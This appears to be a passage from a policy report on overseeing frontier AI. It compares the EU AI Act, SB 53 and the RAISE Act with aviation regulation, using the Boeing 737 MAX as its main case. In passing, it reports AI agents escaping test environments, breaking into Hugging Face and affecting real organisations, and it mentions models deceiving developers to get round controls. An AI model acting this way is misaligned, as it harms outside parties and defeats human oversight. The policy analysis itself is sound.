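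The law may not cover these incidents. Under the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. It exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall within this exemption because they happened during tests. The exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a planned trial, such as trying a hiring tool on real applicants, better than it fits an agent that leaves a closed test by accident.

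The Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no clear consensus, because the Act is product law built around the moment when a product goes on the market. According to Arnold and Llerena, the Hugging Face agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for Sol than for the unreleased model.

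Labs often test models with some safeguards removed, so a broad exemption would make the law weakest when the model was least restricted. Aircraft makers, by contrast, need an experimental certificate from the FAA before they can test-fly even a prototype, and the certificate limits where the prototype may fly.

### Reporting duties in Europe, California and New York

In July 2025, only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California adopted a reporting requirement that September in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law.

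| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Publication | Model report to the AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
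| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a release | Only after release, in the EU market | None | None |

For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The largest fine for one violation in California would equal about 26 minutes' revenue. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits would probably worry the lab more than California's fine.

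SB 53 is stronger in one respect, because a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework. It can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. That requirement would not have prevented Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, which came with a long explanation, but it would make it harder for a company to weaken its framework as quietly as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

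The legislature's first version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban, which the amendments removed, would have given New York legal grounds to stop a release, but the developer would still have made the first judgement about whether the risk was unreasonable.

Definitions limit which incidents all these laws cover. In California, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody could easily meet neither test. The EU Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. OpenAI informed the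 AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the break-in was reportable, but they warn that future incidents may not be.

The Code of Practice fills part of this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. It also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution (summarised in Future of Life Institute, 2025). The Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Aviation has gone further since the 1970s by letting pilots and mechanics report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which isn't their regulator. In many cases, a timely report protects them from a penalty.

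Frontier AI also has no incident investigator separate from its regulators. In the 1970s, Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, from the Department of Transportation, partly because a regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to a crash. The AI Office, by contrast, would have to investigate incidents under rules that it also enforces. Outside evaluators can't always investigate instead, because they may have been involved in the incident. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, was running the test in which Mythos 5 affected real organisations.

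### Access by agreement and access by right

Government institutes started testing frontier models before any law gave them access. The UK institute has worked with the labs by agreement since 2023. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Private evaluators also negotiate access, and the terms can change from one review to the next, as they did for METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

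| Body | Basis for its access | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, for aircraft | Law | Yes, by refusing or suspending a certificate |
| EU AI Office | Law, since August 2026 | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU after release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with the lab | No |
| METR | Agreement with the lab | No |

Under voluntary access, a lab may show a trusted evaluator unfinished work that it would hide from an official who could fine it, and the two sides can arrange a test in days. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, though METR has published conclusions that Anthropic disagreed with. A lab can also decline the next review without breaking any agreement, and readers may never learn that it did.

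Governments can also stop access to a model for reasons other than a safety finding, as happened with Claude Fable 5 after the US export-control directive in June. The directive let the government intervene quickly, but it doesn't replace a process in which someone examines the evidence and explains the decision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has the legal power that AI regulators lack, and it still approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. In the first design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming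 air.

The FAA had delegated most of the certification work to a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The FAA office overseeing them had a few dozen people. Delegation was normal and lawful, and the FAA could not have checked every part of an airliner without it. But an international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Information about it was scattered across documents and went to different groups.

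The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA group responsible for pilot training didn't know either, and at Boeing's request it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

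On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading on Lion Air Flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX on March 11, the EU on March 12, and the United States on March 13.

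The FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. The new version of MCAS compares readings from two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. EASA had largely relied on the FAA's work for the original approval, but this time it examined the design itself and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA did. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA the power to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with those employees. The FAA must now check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature.

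These reforms dealt with design approval and didn't prevent every later failure. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The FAA grounded similar aircraft within a day and then limited how many MAXs Boeing could build.

### What independence would take

The FAA, EASA and the Chinese authority could each ground the 737 MAX, so one authority's mistake didn't bind the others. This weakens the argument, sometimes made from the 737 MAX case, against relying on regulators at all. If Anthropic's chief executive and board misjudge a model, nobody outside the company has comparable power to stop its release. The Commission could intervene later, but only in the European market, and an order to stop sales wouldn't necessarily stop the lab from using the model internally.

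A waiting period would be a modest extension of the EU's powers. A lab might have to submit its model report 30 days before release, and the AI Office could extend the wait if the report had a serious gap. The Office would not have to certify the model as safe, which nobody yet knows how to do. The wait would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones, and a lab might release in other countries first. It also wouldn't have prevented the summer's incidents, which took place in tests. To prevent those, an authority would need power over test conditions, such as whether a model can reach the internet, much as the FAA limits where a prototype may fly.

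An authority also needs information it doesn't know to request. The FAA had a legal right to almost everything about MCAS, but some of its engineers didn't know there was anything new to ask about. A lab should therefore have to notify the AI Office when a model's abilities, tools or internal uses change significantly, and describe the effect of the whole change in one place. Employees also need a protected way to contact officials directly, since Boeing staff had concerns that never reached the right people at the FAA.

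Access is of little use to an authority without enough experts. The unit that enforces the rules for frontier models had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the spring. The omnibus calls for enough permanent technical staff but leaves funding levels to the EU's normal budget process. The Office can hire outside experts for an evaluation, though many of the best qualified people work for labs or hope to. Members of the scientific panel must publish their interests, according to the rules on EUR-Lex. This exposes conflicts of interest but doesn't increase the number of experts available.

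Boeing paid the employees who acted for the FAA, and the international panel heard reports of undue pressure on them. An authority can take money from the companies it regulates if the law sets the amount and the companies can't choose who examines them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers nearly all its costs in fees from the companies it licenses. METR has said it doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Not taking payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still can't examine a model unless the lab gives it access.
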